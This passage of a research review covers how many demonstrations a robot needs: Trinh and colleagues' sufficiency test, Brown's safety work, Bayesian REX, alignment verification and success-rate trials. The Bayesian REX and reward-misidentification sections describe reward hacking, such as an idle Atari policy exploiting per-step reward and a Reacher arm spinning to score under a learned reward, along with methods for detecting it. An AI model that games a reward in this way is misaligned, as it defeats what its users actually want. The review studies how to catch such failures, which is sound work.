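The number of demonstrations needed in the discrete tasks is less impressive. Under the improvement criterion, the robot saw the right action in 67% of the states before it stopped, which did not save much teaching. Trinh and colleagues describe the figure for the regret criterion as similar. In the continuous tasks, about six trajectories were enough. A preliminary experiment on a 5-by-5 grid had looked more promising, with bounds close to zero after five or six demonstrations, or about a quarter of the states. The paper does not explain the difference.

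The simulated teacher chose states at random, and many of them taught the robot little, which partly explains the 67%. In a separate experiment, the robot asked for more demonstrations when the ones it received were redundant or ambiguous, as it should. Letting the robot choose the state, with the rule from ActiveVaR, reduced the share of states it needed by about 13% under either criterion, but it would still have to see more than half of them.

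Trinh and colleagues also replaced some of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The F1 score stayed above 0.95 until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and the rate of premature stops stayed below 5% until about 20% were. As the share of suboptimal demonstrations grew, the robot more often stopped before its policy was good enough, but the number of demonstrations it requested showed no clear trend.

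### Tests with people

Eleven people from the university campus, aged 18 to 55, taught the simulated robot through an online interface. Each completed six rounds, one for each combination of the two discrete tasks and the three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. In the gridworld, they saw a set of reward weights and taught the robot to reach the goal while avoiding low-reward cells. In the driving task, they wrote their own weights for the three lanes, collisions and dirt patches. After the robot stopped, they rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched what they had intended. The new test used α = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.3.

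| | New test | Convergence | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states shown, gridworld | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states shown, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Average rating, gridworld | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The new test needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both tasks, and over 60% fewer than it had needed in simulation at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples than the random teacher did, which seems likely, though the study did not measure it. On average, 14% of the participants' demonstrations in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, both within the range that the robot had tolerated in simulation.

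The differences in ratings were not statistically significant (p was between 0.05 and 0.1 in both tasks). Trinh and colleagues think people may have used the scale differently. Their Kruskal-Wallis test could not correct for this because it treats the ratings for each rule as coming from separate groups of people. Every participant rated all three rules, so a test that compared each person's own ratings might have been more sensitive, though with eleven people it might still not have shown a significant difference.

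Trinh and colleagues claim more than this in the abstract, where they say the study shows that the approach "successfully enables robots to perform at users' desired performance levels". But the participants did not choose a performance level, since the threshold was 0.3 for everyone. In another version of the abstract, on the website of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Trinh and colleagues say that a robot can "perform exactly as intended", which average ratings of 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5 do not support. Because the reward weights were known in every round, the researchers could have checked performance more directly by computing the robot's true regret and comparing it with 0.3, but their results for the study give only ratings and the share of states. The study does support the claim that people could teach the robot with far fewer demonstrations and were, on average, fairly satisfied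 with the result.

### Limits and the authors' replies

The robot has to run MCMC again after every demonstration, and Trinh and colleagues list the computation this takes as a limitation. They suggest using successor features, a technique for reusing the results of planning under one reward function when planning under another. This would reduce the computation in each MCMC step, but the robot would still have to take many steps for each demonstration.

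Like the 2018 bound, the test also depends on the rationality parameter β. Brown and his coauthors propose a calibration stage before the lesson, in which the robot would estimate how reliable the person is and set β to match. This might have helped in the noise experiment, where the robot did not ask for more evidence as the teacher got worse. However, calibration would take up some of the person's time, which the test is meant to save.

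Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person share the same features, and that the robot can translate the person's states and actions into its own. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but say that such assumptions are common in the field and that recent work on learning features from people makes them more realistic. This is a reasonable defense of the research program, but it does not help a robot that is missing a feature today, like the dishwasher robot with no feature for wood.

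Trinh and colleagues did not try the test on a physical robot for their 2024 paper. They describe deployment as adding the algorithms to the robot's software and having a person available to demonstrate by remote control, by moving the robot's arm or on video. In their simulations, however, the robot was always given its exact state. A real robot has to estimate its state from its sensors, and the bound does not account for errors in those estimates.

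## The test within Brown's safety research, and work up to 2026

The sufficiency test belongs to a research program that Brown (2025) divides into three parts in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*. An AI system should track its uncertainty about what people want, choose behavior that works well despite that uncertainty, and ask for more input when it is too uncertain to act.

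The test uses the first part to serve the third, because the robot measures its uncertainty to decide whether to keep asking. Brown says the result shows "for the first time" that an AI system can know how many demonstrations it needs. This slightly overstates the result, since the robot only knows it has seen enough when it stops, and cannot tell the person in advance how many demonstrations it will need. Brown had already made almost the same claim about his 2017 and 2018 work in a research statement written before the test existed.

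The test does not use the second part, in which Brown and his coauthors train a policy to do well under many plausible reward functions at once. If the robot chose the policy with the lowest value-at-risk instead of the best policy for the most probable reward function, the value-at-risk would be the same or lower, and the robot might need fewer demonstrations.

Brown argues that human input is part of robustness, because what counts as robust is "ultimately determined by the human user". Much other research on robust machine learning tries to withstand human input or do without it. A robot that never drops a plate while loading the dishwasher still fails if it loads wooden spoons that the user wants washed by hand. The argument is strong for tasks that depend on preferences, but weaker for mechanical problems such as a slipping gripper, which information about preferences can't fix. Brown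 also acknowledges that human input can be inconsistent and ambiguous, and that every question interrupts somebody. A robot that depends on people's answers therefore needs a way to know when to stop asking.

### Faster posteriors and reward hacking

The test is slow because the robot has to sample a new posterior after every demonstration. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a much faster way to sample when people rank demonstrations. Ordinary Bayesian IRL requires planning for every sample. For an Atari video game, that planning took more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics card, so 100,000 samples would take over a century.

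Their method, Bayesian REX, compares whole trajectories instead. If R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, the probability that a person ranks τ₂ above τ₁ is

exp(β·R(τ₂)) / (exp(β·R(τ₁)) + exp(β·R(τ₂))).

This requires only adding up rewards along recorded trajectories, with no planning. Brown and colleagues first trained a neural network to compress each game screen into 64 features, using tasks such as predicting the next screen or working out which action the player had taken. They then froze the network and defined the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Because the feature totals of the 12 demonstrations stay fixed, evaluating a new set of weights takes only a few hundred multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

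Bayesian REX is faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL, but it did significantly worse on small grids with more than five optimal demonstrations. It did better when the demonstrations were suboptimal but ranked.

Brown and colleagues used the samples to look for reward hacking, in which a policy scores well under the learned reward without doing what the person wanted. They computed each policy's return under every sampled reward function and took the 5th percentile as a lower bound. In two games, they included a policy that did nothing:

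| Game and policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, optimized for the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy lasted until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. If a learned reward function gives even a small positive reward at each step, a game that long earns a high total. The average was therefore misleadingly high, but the lower bound revealed the risk.

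In Breakout, the policy with the lowest bound was by far the best player, so a low bound is not proof of reward hacking. The policy had reached parts of the game never shown in the demonstrations, which had a top score of 32, so the posterior contained little evidence about those parts. Brown and colleagues then added one game by this policy, ranked above the demonstrations, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. The best player's bound rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. A low bound is better treated as a reason to ask the person another question, as in the sufficiency test.

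The regret version of the sufficiency test cannot fully use this speed. Bayesian REX bounds a policy's return, but calculating regret also requires the best policy's return under each sampled reward function. Even the minimum of 59 samples would require 59 rounds of reinforcement learning. At 10 hours each, they would take about 25 days on one machine before the robot could decide whether to ask for another demonstration. The 2024 paper's other criterion, improvement over a baseline, is more promising because it requires only the feature totals of the robot's policy and the baseline, not the best policy. Its formula would still have to be corrected for baselines with negative returns.

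### When the person tests the robot

A robot that assesses itself relies on its own model of the person. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead proposed a "driver's test" that a person could give to a robot. They call a robot ε-value aligned if its regret under the person's reward function is at most ε from every state, whereas the sufficiency test concerns only expected regret over the usual starting states.

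In the simplest case, the person can write down their reward function, and the robot acts optimally for some weighted sum of the same features. For each state, the tester's software compares the feature totals that follow from a best action with those that follow from a worse one. Each such pair gives one condition, that the robot's weights must favor the best action. The software then removes the many redundant conditions.

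In one small grid, the goal was worth +50, an ordinary cell −1 and a water cell −50. Two questions were enough: whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and whether it preferred ordinary cells to water. Any robot that satisfies the assumptions and answers both correctly is aligned in that grid.

With many learned policies, the person can only ask what the robot would do in a particular state. This makes exact verification impossible, because a policy that sometimes acts at random could give the right answer once and a wrong one later. If the person also cannot write down the reward function, the software has to learn it from their choices between trajectories. In a driving simulator, the best tests built this way were 100% accurate when a simulated person made the choices, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study where real people made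 the choices, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

Such a test could still catch errors the robot cannot detect, like a missing feature for wood. A person who asks where the robot would put a wooden spoon will see the mistake. But the person has to think of asking about the spoon, and the proofs do not cover this case because they assume shared features.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

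In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He, Brown and colleagues studied how learned rewards can go wrong even with plentiful data. They use "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward makes accurate predictions on test data but produces poor behavior when a policy optimizes it.

In one of their three simulated tasks, Reacher, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. A neural network learned the reward from 52,326 preferences between pairs of trajectories and predicted 96.6% of the test preferences correctly. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

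| Reacher | Policy trained on learned reward | Policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return under the learned reward | 44.99 | 3.40 |
| Return under the true reward | −42.72 | −5.56 |
| Success rate | 10% | 83% |

The first policy folded the arm and spun it. The learned reward was higher for this than for reaching the target, so the fault was in the reward, not in the policy's training.

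The cause is easier to see in their feeding task, where a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Most of the training trajectories approached from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than the distance between them. It therefore gave even higher rewards for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

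These experiments do not test Brown's bounds directly, because each network produced a single reward estimate instead of a posterior. A posterior would help if it included both signed difference and distance as explanations. If the demonstrations fit both equally well, a policy that overshoots the mouth would have high regret under one of them, and the robot would keep asking for demonstrations. But if the robot has no feature for distance, it cannot build one by changing the weight on the signed difference, and more demonstrations could make it more confident in a wrong reward.

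Giving the robot every feature that might matter is also risky. In Reacher, performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed features that had no effect on the true reward. The results also give reason for caution about the held-out-set rule that Trinh and colleagues used for comparison, since a robot can match held-out examples for the wrong reasons. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting data that covers more situations and asking the person more questions, which is how the two extra rankings helped in Breakout.

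### The NSF project, 2024 to 2027

Brown's current project aims to extend the bounds beyond demonstrations and rankings. Brown's CV lists a grant of $439,425 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for 2024 to 2027. It comes from the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which NSF runs with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to support systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". The slides for a talk in February 2025, Brown, in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, give three goals:

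- Probabilistic performance bounds for rewards learned from any type of human feedback.
- "Unit tests" that check whether rewards and policies are aligned.
- Policies that remain good when the reward is uncertain.

The slides present the sufficiency test just before the first goal and value alignment verification just before the second.

For the first goal, the main difficulty is modeling people. Once the robot has samples from a posterior, it can compute the bound the same way for any kind of feedback, but each kind needs its own likelihood. To learn from an emergency stop, for example, the robot needs to know how likely the person was to press the button under each candidate reward function, allowing for presses that are mistaken or late. Each model may need its own version of β, and the 2018 experiments showed how overconfident a bound can become when β is too high. Brown's research statement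 proposes a theory of how demanding and reliable different kinds of input are, and ways to calibrate how well a person provides each kind.

As of mid-2026, none of the publication titles on Brown's CV mentioned a bound for all types of feedback. The papers from 2025 and 2026 are mainly about surgical robots, assistive exoskeletons, groups of robots and attacks on policies that imitate demonstrations. One proposes a new measure of uncertainty for surgical robots, which is related to the project's aims but much narrower.

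### A limit on the number of questions

Trinh and colleagues did not prove that a lesson will ever end. If a person demonstrates nothing but plates, the robot could go on asking forever. In their 2025 paper on PAC apprenticeship learning, Bajgar and colleagues proved that the expected number of demonstrations is finite if the robot chooses its questions well. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their criterion is

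P(regret(π, R*) ≤ ε | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

which is the sufficiency condition with α = 1 − δ, except that they measure regret in raw units of reward. The proof shows that the robot always has a useful question available until some policy meets the criterion:

1. If too much probability remains on regret above ε, the robot must be at risk of a serious mistake somewhere. In at least one of the |S| states, the probability is at least δ/|S| that its action is worse than the best one by (1 − γ)ε or more.
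2. The robot chooses the action most likely to be optimal in each state. With |A| actions available, this choice is optimal with probability at least 1/|A|. The robot's action in the risky state could therefore be either optimal or clearly wrong. A softmax teacher would behave differently in the two cases, so watching the teacher there provides at least a fixed amount of information on average.
3. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain this much information only a limited number of times.

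Dividing the greatest possible initial uncertainty by the smallest gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations:

4 · ln 3 · |A|³ · (|A| − 1)⁴ · |S|² / (δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion. In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid, a variant of their method met the criterion for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 demonstrations of a single action each. The theorem proves that the questions must eventually succeed, but the number it gives is far too large to use in planning how to teach a robot.

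The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, a robot that knows how its actions affect the world, and a softmax teacher with a known β. Like the 2018 guarantee, the result holds only on average over the prior.

The variant's advantage over ActiveVaR on that grid seems to come from the extra weight it gives to states the robot expects to visit often. Without the weighting, the method did only about as well as ActiveVaR, which could adopt the weighting too. To fix ActiveVaR's tendency to ask too early in a path, Bajgar and colleagues also suggest using immediate regret, which counts only the loss from the action in the current state and assumes optimal actions afterwards.

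### Counting successes on a real robot

Many teams that train robot arms settle the number of demonstrations by trial. They train a policy to copy the demonstrated actions and count how often it succeeds. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, did this unusually thoroughly in a study from October 2026. The task was to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on subsets of the same 200 demonstrations and, including side experiments, scored 1,340 attempts over 17 days:

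| Successes / attempts | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

π0.5 and SmolVLA had already learned from other robots' data, while ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. The number of demonstrations that was enough depended on the policy. π0.5 did about as well with 25 as with 200, while ACT needed between 50 and 100 to become reliable. The results at the high end are harder to interpret because Cowling kept the length of training fixed. A model with 200 demonstrations saw each video frame about 17 times less often than one with 12, so some policies may have stopped improving for lack of training.

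One failure had little to do with the number of demonstrations. The arm typically stayed still for almost three seconds at the start of a recording, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to do the same. It failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The table gives its results after this change.

These tests have an advantage over the sufficiency test because they measure what happens on the physical robot, including any errors in its sensing. But the team has to collect the demonstrations, train the policies and run the trials before it learns how many were enough. Small trials are also unreliable. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls, the number of successes differed by two on average.

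A policy that only copies actions has no posterior over reward functions, so the robot cannot compute its regret as the sufficiency test requires. A team could still choose a target success rate and a confidence level in advance, then stop collecting demonstrations once a lower bound on the success rate reaches the target. The calculation behind the 59-sample minimum applies here too, so 59 successes in 59 independent trials would give 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. Ten out of ten would give the same confidence only that it is at least 74%. The team would have to retrain and retest the policy after each batch of demonstrations, and repeated checks would weaken the guarantee as they do in the sufficiency test. A success rate also counts a dropped ball and a collision as equally bad, while regret can distinguish them.

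Brown has worked on imitation methods in which the robot asks a person to take over only in unfamiliar or risky states. Asking for help this way does not require a reward posterior either, but it does not by itself bound regret.

A team that wants such a bound could infer a reward posterior separately, from the same demonstrations or from rankings of them, and use it to evaluate the copied policy with the 2018 method. For a camera-guided arm, computing regret would take a lot of computation, but the team could use Bayesian REX to bound the policy's return and compare a policy trained on 50 demonstrations with one trained on 100. The reliability of that comparison would depend on the features, and the Reacher results show that features can be wrong even when predictions on test data are accurate.
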